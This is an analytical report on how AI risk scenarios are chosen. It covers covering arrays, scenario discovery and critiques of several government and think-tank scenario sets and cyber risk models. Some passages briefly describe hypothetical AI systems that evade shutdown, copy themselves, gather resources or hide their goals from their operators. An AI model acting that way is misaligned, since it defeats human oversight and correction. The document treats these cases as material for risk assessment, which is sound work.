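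Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, compared clustering with a program that searches directly for scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. On a standard simulation of neighbourhood segregation, the search did better on all three qualities. It also beat generic archetypes and a scenario matrix. This is some evidence for optimising directly for the desired qualities instead of relying on clustering to produce them, but it comes from one simple model, and the search was designed to do well on those criteria.

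### Working backwards from failure

Two configurations can differ on seven factors and lead to the same harm. Scenario discovery avoids spending effort on such differences by starting with the outcomes. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it in the early 2000s. Lempert (2020) describes its aim as finding the scenarios that best separate futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it misses them. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, set out the steps:

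1. Run a simulation many times while varying all the uncertain inputs.
2. Mark the runs of interest, for instance those in which damage exceeds a threshold.
3. Have an algorithm find a simple rule about the inputs that picks out the marked runs.

The most common algorithm for the last step is PRIM. It begins with a box containing every run and repeatedly shaves off a thin slice, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of marked runs in what remains. It then tries adding slices back. An alternative, CART, splits the runs again and again into smaller groups, which is fully automatic but tends to produce many rules. Analysts judge a box by two ratios:

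$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{marked runs in the box}}{\text{all marked runs}},\qquad \text{density}=\frac{\text{marked runs in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

A larger box usually raises coverage and lowers density. Analysts also want a short rule that they can explain to decision-makers.

Eker and Kwakkel tried this on an invented town that earns money by releasing phosphorus into a lake, where too much phosphorus can cause irreversible damage. They simulated five pollution policies in the same 500 futures, which gave 2,500 runs. In 206 runs, or 8 percent, all four outcomes the town cared about were worse than the median. PRIM found a box that contained 98.5 percent of these bad runs, and 65 percent of the runs in the box were bad. A planner could therefore replace the 206 bad runs with one description of the conditions that produce nearly all of them.

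They also tested whether careful selection leads to better decisions. A computer scored more than 72 million possible sets of four from the 206 bad runs, and they chose the set with the most diverse outcomes. They then searched for good policies under each of the four runs, and repeated the search with four runs picked at random from the 2,500. The selected runs did not lead to significantly more robust policies than the random ones. A single random draw on a toy problem is weak evidence, but a selection method that needs this much computation should do better than random selection, and here it didn't clearly do so.

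Scenario discovery needs a simulation that can produce the harm in question. Analysts have such models for lakes and electricity grids, but a model of how a company would respond to a stolen AI system would consist largely of guesses. The algorithm would then find the conditions under which those guesses lead to failure, and it can't find a cause that nobody included as an input.

### Comparing and combining the methods

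| Method | What it selects | What it requires | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cut-off | Events above a set probability | A defensible estimate for each event | Rare disasters, and small risks that add up |
| Consequence cut-off | Events that noticeably change the result | A way to calculate consequences | Events that matter only in combination |
| Covering array | A small set containing every pair or triple of states | The table and its impossible pairs | Dangers that need more factors than the array's strength |
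| Covering every state | The fewest consistent configurations that include each state | Graded consistency ratings | Most pairs of states, and ill-fitting combinations |
| Diversity | The most spread-out set | A measure of distance | Intermediate states, and dangerous neighbours of a chosen case |
| Clustering | One example from each group | A measure of similarity | Unusual configurations |
| Scenario discovery | Conditions under which a plan fails | A simulation and a definition of failure | Failures that the simulation can't produce |

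Analysts often combine these methods, and the order matters. Eker and Kwakkel first kept the runs with bad outcomes, then looked for variety among them. If they had chosen four diverse runs from all 2,500, most might have been harmless. Filtering first for consistency or probability is riskier, because a covering array built afterwards can cover only the pairs that the filter left in.

A covering array is a sensible place to start for AI risks because it needs neither probabilities, which are disputed, nor simulations, which are crude. A reader who finds a danger in one of its cases can change one factor at a time and check whether the danger remains. With ten yes/no factors, this means reading ten more configurations, and it shows which of the original states the danger depends on.

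## How have AI futures been built by crossing uncertainties?

Three teams that crossed uncertainties about AI published enough detail for a reader to retrace how they got from a list of factors to a few scenarios. All three relied on clustering, voting or discussion rather than a covering array.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), written at the US National Intelligence University, builds four scenarios from a survey of experts. British officials then hurriedly prepared five scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dated January 2024 but published in April 2025, describes that work. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with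 two endings each.

| Step | US survey (2022) | British government (2023) | Think tank (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors first listed | 14 | 27 | 25 |
| Factors crossed | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Configurations | 15,116,544 | 32 | 512 |
| Left after consistency rules | No count given | 13 | 210, if the four published rules are complete |
| Final scenarios | 4 | 5 | 5, with two endings each |

### Fifteen million configurations that nobody examined

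The 14 factors in the American study include how fast AI improves, who develops it first and how well governments cooperate. Four factors have four states and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. The text gives a total of 47 states, but the table lists 46, which is the total used in this calculation.

Kilian and colleagues asked people from AI companies, universities, government and online forums to rate each state separately. They received 79 responses on how likely the states were and 42 on how much impact each would have on society and security. Many experts found the questions about impact harder to answer with confidence. The highest impact rating, 0.88 out of 1, went to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days.

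The team scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' separate likelihood ratings. Nobody rated whether the two could occur together, so a contradictory pair can score higher than one that fits naturally. Respondents gave "low capability", in which AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, a likelihood of 0.27. They gave a slow transition 0.33 and a fast takeoff 0.45. Low capability therefore averages 0.30 with a slow transition and 0.36 with a fast takeoff, although the definitions make the second pair impossible.

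The team then applied a clustering algorithm to 1,120 of these pairs, not to whole configurations. The 46 states form only 981 pairs from different factors, so the calculation must have included something else. The appendix defines three additional "superintelligence scenarios", and similar labels appear in the study's network analysis. Counting those three as a fifteenth factor gives 1,119 pairs. If that explains the figure, the consistency check removed almost no pairs except those within the same factor.

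The clusters therefore group pairs with similar scores, whether or not their states fit together. The most severe of the four scenarios, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff, an arms race, centralised control and power-seeking AI, each with an impact rating of at least 0.75. These states may well belong together, but the clustering is not evidence that they do. The clustering also could not identify disasters made of states that look mild separately, and finding such disasters is a main reason for crossing factors.

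The ratings are still a useful record of opinion in 2022. Respondents rated 20 to 40 years as the most likely time for AI to become able to do most cognitive work (0.66), and rated less than 20 years at 0.42. Four years later, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) included a scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

### Merging and dropping factors

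The two later teams used much smaller tables. For its original set, the Government Office for Science began with 27 smaller uncertainties (its table lists 28), from self-improvement in AI systems to professional skills in the UK. It grouped them into five factors (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation), each with two opposite ends. This gave 32 configurations. If each of the 27 uncertainties had been a yes/no factor, there would have been 134 million. The grouping therefore reduced the number by a factor of more than four million, and the later consistency check reduced it by a factor of about 2.5.

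Merging uncertainties ties together things that could vary separately. At the "higher use" end, AI is part of daily life, businesses disclose where they use it, and the authorities consult the public. At the "lower use" end, AI is less common, businesses don't disclose their use of it, and the authorities ignore public opinion. No configuration has AI in every office and hospital while companies conceal it and people resent it, though that future is easy to imagine and probably more dangerous than either end.

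The Government Office for Science called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored some of the complexity when it wrote the stories, after it had already chosen which configurations to write about. In the 2026 edition, it separated job losses from the use of AI after reviewers commented on the earlier grouping. As a result, the edition contrasts two scenarios in which businesses use AI widely. Most workers keep a role in "Augmented Growth", while businesses use AI to replace people in "Transformation Economy".

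The think tank dropped factors instead of merging them. According to its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations identified 25 factors that could change important decisions, although its published lists name only 22. It kept nine that seemed as causally independent of one another as possible:

| Factor | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does routine desk work of more than five steps |
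| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
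| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on advanced AI |

These definitions are much more precise than the British ones. In 2030, someone could check which of the nine had come true, whereas a British bundle such as "higher use" could turn out only partly right.

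The dropped factors include AI companies' security against theft, a shortage of training data, and a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most advanced AI chips. The centre classified these as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effects on the nine it kept. Stolen model weights, for instance, could narrow the American lead. Leaving these factors out keeps the table small but hides differences that matter for risk. A lead narrowed by theft calls for different precautions from one narrowed by good Chinese research.

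Some of the dropped factors still appear in the stories told in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. A shortage of data halts progress in "Plateau", and an invasion of Taiwan occurs in another ending, "Hot War". The writers could add such events from general knowledge, but the table gave them no systematic way to combine a theft or an invasion with everything else.

CEPS's *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025) crosses four axes with two outcomes each: whether governments coordinate AI rules, whether markets or governments drive research, whether capabilities grow exponentially or level off, and whether AI automates work or assists workers. The grid has 16 configurations, few enough for a workshop to consider every one. Participants used them to explore policies for Europe. None of the axes covers safety or misuse.

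### Reconstructing the British consistency check

The Government Office for Science cut 32 configurations to 13 by comparing each end of every axis with both ends of the others and eliminating combinations that seemed "particularly implausible or incoherent". Its methods chapter doesn't name the eliminated pairs, so a reader can't dispute them one by one, as with the Norwegian defence table.

If the team struck only pairs, at least one of the 13 configurations on the shortlist had high global cooperation. Ruling out high cooperation altogether would have left 16 configurations, and striking any further pair would have left 12 or fewer, so the team could not have reached 13 that way. None of the final five scenarios has high cooperation, so the experts must have voted it down, or the writers must have changed it later.

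The same argument applies to access and safety. In the final set, open access always comes with low safety and controlled access with high safety. If the team had ruled out both opposite pairings, 16 configurations would again have remained, with no way to get from 16 to 13. At least one of those pairings, open access with high safety or controlled access with low safety, therefore passed the consistency check and was dropped later.

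### The think tank's four rules

The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis partly because of Norway's example, and it published four of the rules it used to discard configurations:

| Combination, as printed | Reason given | Configurations that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Misalignment is less dangerous when AI is less capable | 128 |
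| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The two leads can't coexist without an agreement | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models, no adequate guardrails | Cases of misuse matter more for policy | 128 |
| US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | AI wouldn't become such a priority without faster research | 128 |

If all four are exclusions, 210 configurations remain. Automated research, alignment and rivalry can combine in five of eight ways. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement can combine in seven of eight, and open weights and guardrails in three of four. Useful agents can take either value, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

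Only the front-runner rule is about a contradiction, and its wording is inconsistent. A narrow US lead is defined as less than one year, but the explanation of the rule describes it as at least one year. Under the original definition, an American developer can't be a year ahead of everybody and also less than a year ahead of China. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everybody, the top American developer would still count as "less than 1 year ahead" of it. Read literally, the rule therefore discards a clear Chinese lead in a world without an agreement, a case that a risk analyst would probably want to keep.

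The Centre for Future Generations dropped the case in which anyone can download powerful models but large-scale misuse doesn't occur. It did this "not because it is unlikely" but to limit the number of scenarios and focus on misuse, which it considered more relevant to policy. However, the combination printed in its open-weight rule is the opposite one, open-weight models without adequate guardrails, where misuse is easiest. This is probably a slip, because the final set includes an ending called "Decentralised mayhem", in which people remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and criminals use it for a wave of hacking. Correcting it still leaves 210 configurations.

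It is reasonable to drop a harmless future when looking for harm, as long as nobody later uses the scenarios to judge whether open-weight models are harmful on balance. The set does include a calmer ending, "A bright winter", in which people benefit from open models. But general AI progress has stalled in that ending, so it can't represent a world where very powerful models are open and people rarely misuse them.

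The rivalry rule depends on the centre's assumption that governments will not compete seriously until AI speeds up research. That may be right, but they could also race towards a capability that neither has yet. The centre's definition of rivalry requires only that both governments launch very large projects, which they could do based on a prediction.

The alignment rule removes futures that the team thought less dangerous. In the 2026 British scenario "Open Frontier", AI progress has slowed, yet rogue systems still gather resources, copy themselves in vast numbers and evade shutdown. A limited system that nobody can control belongs on a list of risks whether or not it is likely, and analysts can estimate its probability afterwards.

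The rules also allow some strange combinations. In 84 of the 210 that remain, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine desk work of more than five steps. A panel checking every pair would probably have ruled out this pairing, leaving 126 combinations. The centre may have published only its most interesting rules, or it may have dealt with such cases during grouping, so the team may not have worked with the 210 combinations that the published rules produce.

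### Voting and grouping

The Government Office for Science let experts vote to choose five scenarios from 13 configurations, which can yield 1,287 different sets of five. It wanted the five to be "sufficiently diverse and interesting". A vote on individual scenarios measures how many people like each one, not how diverse the set is, so five popular scenarios can easily resemble one another unless the organisers ask people to compare complete sets.

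The Centre for Future Generations started with 512 configurations and grouped the 210 that remained into ten main narratives. The team chose the narratives it considered essential for policymakers, then asked whether changing another factor would alter the story enough to justify a separate scenario. Through these judgments about relevance and similarity, the team reduced the set by a factor of 21, compared with about 2.4 in the earlier step from 512 to 210.

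One of its examples combines automated AI research, a narrow US lead and no international agreement. Applying the published rules leaves 24 configurations that match this description, and a method for aligning advanced AI exists in half of them. A single story might represent all 24 for someone studying US–China tensions. Someone studying the loss of control over AI would need at least two, because the greatest danger may be a war between governments that control their systems if the method exists, while the systems may escape both governments if it doesn't.

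Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on drafts of the ten narratives, which the team revised into the ten published endings between September 2024 and April 2025. The comments and current events added material that the original crossing had not supplied. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rival blocs might settle into a long standoff, and the final set included both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, the team also rewrote an ending of its "Take-off" scenario so that more countries and developers took part.

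The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis because it could handle more than two axes. However, it arranges the finished scenarios by only two questions, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development. This makes the scenarios easier to remember, but readers who rely on that overview won't notice which combinations of the other factors are missing.

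### Leaving out benign futures and new policies

The Government Office for Science left new UK government interventions out of its scenarios because officials were meant to use the scenarios to test such interventions. If a scenario already included a strict licensing system for AI, adding a licensing policy to it would seem to change nothing. The office also left out largely benign futures. Most experts it consulted thought that avoiding the risks and securing the benefits would require government action, so a future without new action had to be difficult.

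A list of dangers can leave out happy endings with little loss, but leaving out favourable conditions is a bigger problem because harm can still occur under them. For example, countries that cooperate closely might all adopt the same AI system and then suffer from the same hidden fault. Scenarios without new policies also miss harms that a policy causes, such as when a rule drives developers to countries with weaker safeguards.

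None of the office's scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation, so readers can't compare a cooperative future with the others. This weakens one of the office's findings. The office recommends stronger international collaboration and calls the difficulty of managing AI without global measures "a consistent theme of the scenarios". The recommendation may well be right, but its support comes from the experts' general judgment.

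The think tank made the opposite choice by treating an international agreement as one of its nine factors. Its "Diplomacy" scenario can therefore be used to explore what might go wrong after governments act, but it is less suitable for testing whether they should sign such an agreement.

### Which pairs appear in the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science scored its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis, so readers can measure their coverage. On the access axis, 1 means a few companies control AI and 5 means it is open.

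| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Values of 4 and 5 are treated here as the high end of an axis, 1 and 2 as the low end, and 3 as neither. The five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of ends, which makes 40 combinations. The scenarios contain 24 of them (60 percent). Five configurations picked at random from the original 32 would contain about 32 combinations on average, and five chosen to include as many as possible could contain at least 38. Six configurations could include all 40 if they formed a covering array, a set chosen so that every combination appears at least once.

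That comparison is somewhat unfair to the British set, because some pairs may be impossible and the random configurations have no middle scores. Counting a 3 as both ends raises the total to 34. Even then, two of the six missing pairs concern access and safety, as no scenario is both open and safe or both controlled and unsafe.

An official weighing the release of open models would therefore struggle to use the set. Both scenarios with open access go badly, but both also have poor safety, so the official can't tell how much of the trouble comes from openness. For listing risks, the more serious gap is that the set omits a future in which a few companies keep powerful AI to themselves and fail to make it safe, which is a standard worry about losing control of AI.

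The 2026 edition fills that gap. The Government Office for Science rewrote all five scenarios and scored them on six axes, with "security" replacing safety and "distribution" replacing access:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
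| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In "Take-Off", an American public-private partnership controls the most advanced systems, one of which hides its goals from the people running it. The office added "Augmented Growth", in which cooperation is high, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That scenario still includes no new UK policies, so the office no longer treats them as necessary for a fairly good future.

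Coverage hasn't improved overall. By the stricter count, the new set contains 34 of 60 pairs of ends, or 57 percent. Wide distribution still appears only with low security. The highest capability also appears only with low security, so readers can't use the set to explore what might go wrong after developers build extremely capable systems that do what they are told, such as the systems giving their owners enormous power.

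The scenarios also never combine high capability with low adoption. The office generally assumed that better AI would be used more widely, because reliability creates trust and new applications, but it acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. A few organisations could therefore have very capable AI that hardly anyone else uses, by the office's own account, yet none of its scenarios describes this future. The methods chapter repeats the counts of 32 and 13 from 2023 but gives no equivalent for the new table, which has 64 configurations, so readers can't tell whether anyone considered that future and rejected it.

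The states also went out of date. In 2023, the low end of capability meant AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. The office reports that by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that took people about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50 percent. The office moved the whole scale up, so a capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Under the old definition, an "AI Disappoints" scenario would describe a future that had already become impossible four years before the date it was set in.

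## How are actors, targets and types of harm crossed in AI risk models?

Adding one more scenario takes a team of writers a few days. A risk model takes more work because experts have to supply a number for every step from the attack to the damage, so the choice of combinations matters even more here than it did for AI futures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For cyberattacks, it crosses attackers, targets and methods of attack, which gives 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method and builds nine models.

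### From 560 combinations to nine models

The total of 560 appears to come from multiplying five attacker levels, 16 targets and seven types of attack. The attacker levels run from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The seven types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service, come from a study of real incidents. Dividing 560 by the 35 pairs of attacker level and attack type gives 16 targets, which is the number of critical infrastructure sectors that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recognises.

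The team considered five factors but dropped two. It thought the attacker's intent followed from the actor and the attack, and the target's level of defence followed from the target. Dropping the level of defence caused a difficulty later. The team had to divide targets into small and large to study whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims, and the 560 combinations don't contain that distinction.

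It then merged the sectors into four groups, which would leave 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations. The groups as printed name only 13 sectors. Dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear sites are on CISA's list but not in any group. The team also replaced the seven attack types with descriptions of whole attacks, because a type such as phishing is often only one step. The nine models therefore have no exact place in the original table, but they can be arranged by attacker and target:

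| Attacker | Money or valuable data | State secrets | Critical infrastructure | Transport and emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | | | |
| OC2 | Data theft; sale of stolen access | | | |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | | | |
| OC4 | | | Sabotage of small facilities; sabotage of large facilities | |
| OC5 | | Espionage | | |

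Only five of the 20 cells contain a model, and each level of attacker is paired with only one kind of target. Both ransomware models are in the first column, so neither matches the 2021 ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the US East Coast.

The gaps also limit comparisons between the models. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and suggest that differences in targets and attack types may partly explain this. Nobody can check that explanation with the nine models, because the target changes whenever the attacker moves from OC3 to OC4 or from OC4 to OC5. A model of OC3 attackers against infrastructure would help more than another model in the first column.

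The two pairs that differ only in target size show its effect more clearly. For ransomware, the models suggest that AI draws more attackers to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. For sabotage, they suggest that AI increases the number of attackers more for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks more for small ones.

### What one combination costs

Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product:

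$$\text{damage}=\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

If 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs 500,000 dollars, the annual damage is 100 million dollars. AI could increase all four numbers. If it raised each by 50 percent, the damage would be about five times as high.

The team first uses past data to estimate what the numbers would be without AI. Experts then estimate them for several levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest task that the AI can solve in a test of hacking skill. For ransomware against small firms, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels, with a range and written reasons for each of the 50 estimates. After a discussion, there was a second round. One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team approached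 43 experts and nine agreed. At a month per model, the same group would need almost 47 years for all 560 combinations.

People supplied the AI estimates for only that one risk model. For the others, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, much as Ross and Ross did for Germany's energy transition. On the risk model with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

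Simulated experts make it practical to estimate more scenarios, but these results suggest that they may understate how much AI adds to the risk. Ranking scenarios estimated by people against scenarios estimated by a language model would also be misleading, since the choice of judge could affect the estimates more than real differences between the scenarios do.

### Past attacks and new ones

The two papers give slightly different rules for choosing combinations:

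| General method | What it means | Nearest rule in the cyber study |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data | Prefer attacks with a record, but add a few novel features for variety | Historical prevalence |
| Plausibility | Remove uncommon or unrealistic combinations | Realism |
| Capabilities | Include attacks in which the AI's abilities affect the risk most | Expected uplift, meaning that AI noticeably helps the attacker |
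| Throughput | Include attacks that AI lets people carry out on a larger scale | Expected uplift |
| Novelty | Look for attacks that only AI makes possible | No separate rule |

The cyber study also removes near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine its list over several rounds.

In the general method, the first two rules prune the table before the other three guide the choice among what remains, which works against novelty. The cyber study gives an amateur attacking critical infrastructure as an example of an unrealistic combination, because amateurs generally can't do it. But AI might change that, and the study's own "expected uplift" rule includes the ability to reach better-defended targets. If the team judges realism by what attackers can do without AI, it removes such a combination before asking what AI would add.

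Attacks with a history are a more practical choice because the method measures how much AI multiplies an existing risk, and an attack that never happens has a baseline of zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline has no such attackers or attempts, so experts can't say that AI would double or triple them. They would have to estimate the numbers from nothing, which is harder.

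Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards familiar scenarios but think it may be justified, because their estimates cover the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. This is reasonable for a yearly forecast, but less so if the forecast is used to decide whether to release a model's weights, since copies could remain in use for years. The nine risk models can't be used to test the assumption because they contain little that is new.

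A scenario can be new because it combines existing states in a new way or because the states themselves are new. Amateurs attacking a power station is a new combination of existing states, so the table already contains it and the team only has to keep it. Some experts also suggested an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. The actor, target and attack in that scenario are all new, so the team would have to add them to the table before crossing could produce it. Crossing factors is most useful for finding new combinations of existing states, so it is a pity to discard those combinations as unrealistic.

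In a useful test of its reviewers' attention, the team sent one expert 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The team could test the selection of scenarios in a similar way, by deleting an important one from the list and checking whether the reviewers noticed.

### One aspect at a time

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. It sorts the system's "aspects" into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning, and domain knowledge is its knowledge of particular subjects, such as biology. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of the world where harm occurs. Each category branches into finer levels, down to individual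 hazards.

Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". That description fits the full taxonomy, but Wisakanto and colleagues consider a complete list impossible and sample the hazards instead of crossing everything, mainly through what they call bottleneck analysis. The assessor raises one aspect to the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For each aspect, the assessor considers harm both from the system doing something well and from it failing.

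Analyzing 40 aspects one at a time takes 40 rounds. The same 40 aspects form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and treating every aspect as present or absent gives about a trillion combinations. Only the more thorough versions of the method have assessors examine pairs. For three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on threats that are already known or that someone has thought up.

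Like screening by consequence, changing one aspect at a time can miss a danger that needs two changes. Suppose a system has strong reasoning but little knowledge of cybersecurity and no privileged access to a network. Increasing either its knowledge or its access might reveal nothing alarming, although increasing both would let it plan a serious attack. Checking pairs of changes would catch this. If the system also lacked strong reasoning, the danger would need three changes, and the method would find it only if somebody had already thought of it, because it relies on brainstorming rather than a systematic check for triples.

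An organisation also decides beforehand how thorough its assessment will be. The quickest versions look only at broad groups of aspects and skip interactions, so a reassuring result from one is not evidence that the system is free of dangerous pairs of aspects.

The method saves further time by using rough estimates, with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. Rough estimates could also help with SaferAI's approach. Touzet and colleagues want to focus limited resources on the scenarios likely to contribute most to the total risk, but picking those scenarios requires some idea of how large each risk is. At ten minutes each, a panel could roughly rate all 140 of SaferAI's grouped combinations in about 23 hours, then model the worst in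 detail.

### Seven dimensions without a crossed table

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers what looks like a ready-made morphological field:

| Dimension | States |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
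| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved in the activity, or to outsiders |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

These states would give 3 × 2⁶ = 192 configurations, but Chin doesn't generate them. He starts with six widely discussed risks and describes each along the seven dimensions. AI companies already test for three of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. He added the other three, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, partly because their combinations of states were different. The dimensions therefore had some influence on the selection, though far less than in a full crossing.

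Many of Chin's entries are "variable". Even if each of these counts as every possible state, his six risks cover only 31 or 40 of the 192 configurations, depending on whether one uses his summary table or his text, which disagree about gradual loss of control. Among the configurations covered, those where the harm may be intentional all have one agent, a direct chain of causes, harm only to those involved, and no second-order effect. Chin uses the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs reacted to one another, as a precedent for gradual loss of control. A crash that somebody caused deliberately by the same means would not be covered.

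Some of the pattern may come from debatable labels. Chin classifies a biological attack as harming only people involved in the activity, although most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in it. A single configuration can also contain very different dangers. Chin notes that nanoweapons and AI-enabled surveillance share the dimensions of his first risk but would cause harm in different ways. Filling all 192 cells would therefore only produce prompts for scenarios.

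### A table made from existing lists

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, work in the opposite direction. They collect risks that other people have listed and classify them afterwards. By March 2025 their database, based at MIT, held 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. Three causal factors have these shares:

| Factor | First state | Second state | Other or unclear |
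|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, 39% | AI, 41% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional, 34% | Unintentional, 35% | 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

Without the unclear entries, the three factors make eight cells. The four cells for harm before deployment together hold the fewest risks, at most 13 percent of the total, or about 210. If the factors were unrelated, each of these four would contain about 30 risks, compared with 130 to 145 in each cell for harm after deployment. But the factors are probably related, and the real counts can't be worked out from the separate totals for each factor. Based on those totals, the share of risks with a clear value on all three factors could be anywhere from 24 to 69 percent.

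A cell with few entries shows that the 65 documents rarely described a risk in those terms, not that the risk is unlikely or harmless. Writers may have neglected it or left its timing vague. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk as its source presents it, so they put risks with vague timing under "other". A cell with many entries can also mislead, because many of the documents may describe the same danger.

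Finer tables make empty cells even less informative. Crossing all 27 causal combinations, including the unclear ones, with the repository's 24 subdomains of risk gives 648 cells, with an average of 2.5 risks in each. Many cells could be nearly empty just because there are so many of them.

An analyst can still use thin cells to look for scenarios that few lists contain. For "human, intentional, before deployment", they could ask what an employee might do with a powerful model that the company hasn't released. But the repository can't supply a danger that is missing from all 65 sources, and its three factors are too broad to describe a path to harm.

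### The total when most combinations have no model

Murray and colleagues don't provide the single figure for total risk that a regulator would like to compare with a limit, because their scenarios needed so much detail that they sacrificed breadth for depth. Since total risk is a sum over scenarios, their nine models could give at most a lower bound, and only if the estimates were right and the models counted no attack twice. The boundaries between models are not always clear. For instance, the model of criminals who sell stolen access includes damage that the buyers cause later.

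Multiplying the sum by 560/9 to account for the missing combinations would be worse. That would work on average if the sample were random, but the team deliberately chose common attacks that AI was likely to help.

Murray and colleagues propose setting a limit for each modelled scenario based on how it relates to the wider category it represents. Suppose a regulator tolerates 10 billion dollars of damage a year and believes one scenario accounts for a fifth of the total. The limit for that scenario is then 2 billion. If it actually accounts for a twentieth, 2 billion in damage from that scenario means 40 billion overall, four times what the regulator meant to allow.

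AI can also change the share. Let $w$ be the modelled scenarios' share of damage without AI, $u_m$ the factor by which AI multiplies that damage, and $u_n$ the factor for everything else. Total damage then grows by

$$U=w\,u_m+(1-w)\,u_n$$

If the models cover 40 percent of present damage, and AI doubles that damage and triples the rest, total damage grows by a factor of 2.6. An estimate based only on the models would be 2. The models could also overestimate growth, because the team favoured attacks that AI helps, and these may grow faster than the rest. Attacks that cause no damage today need a separate term, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

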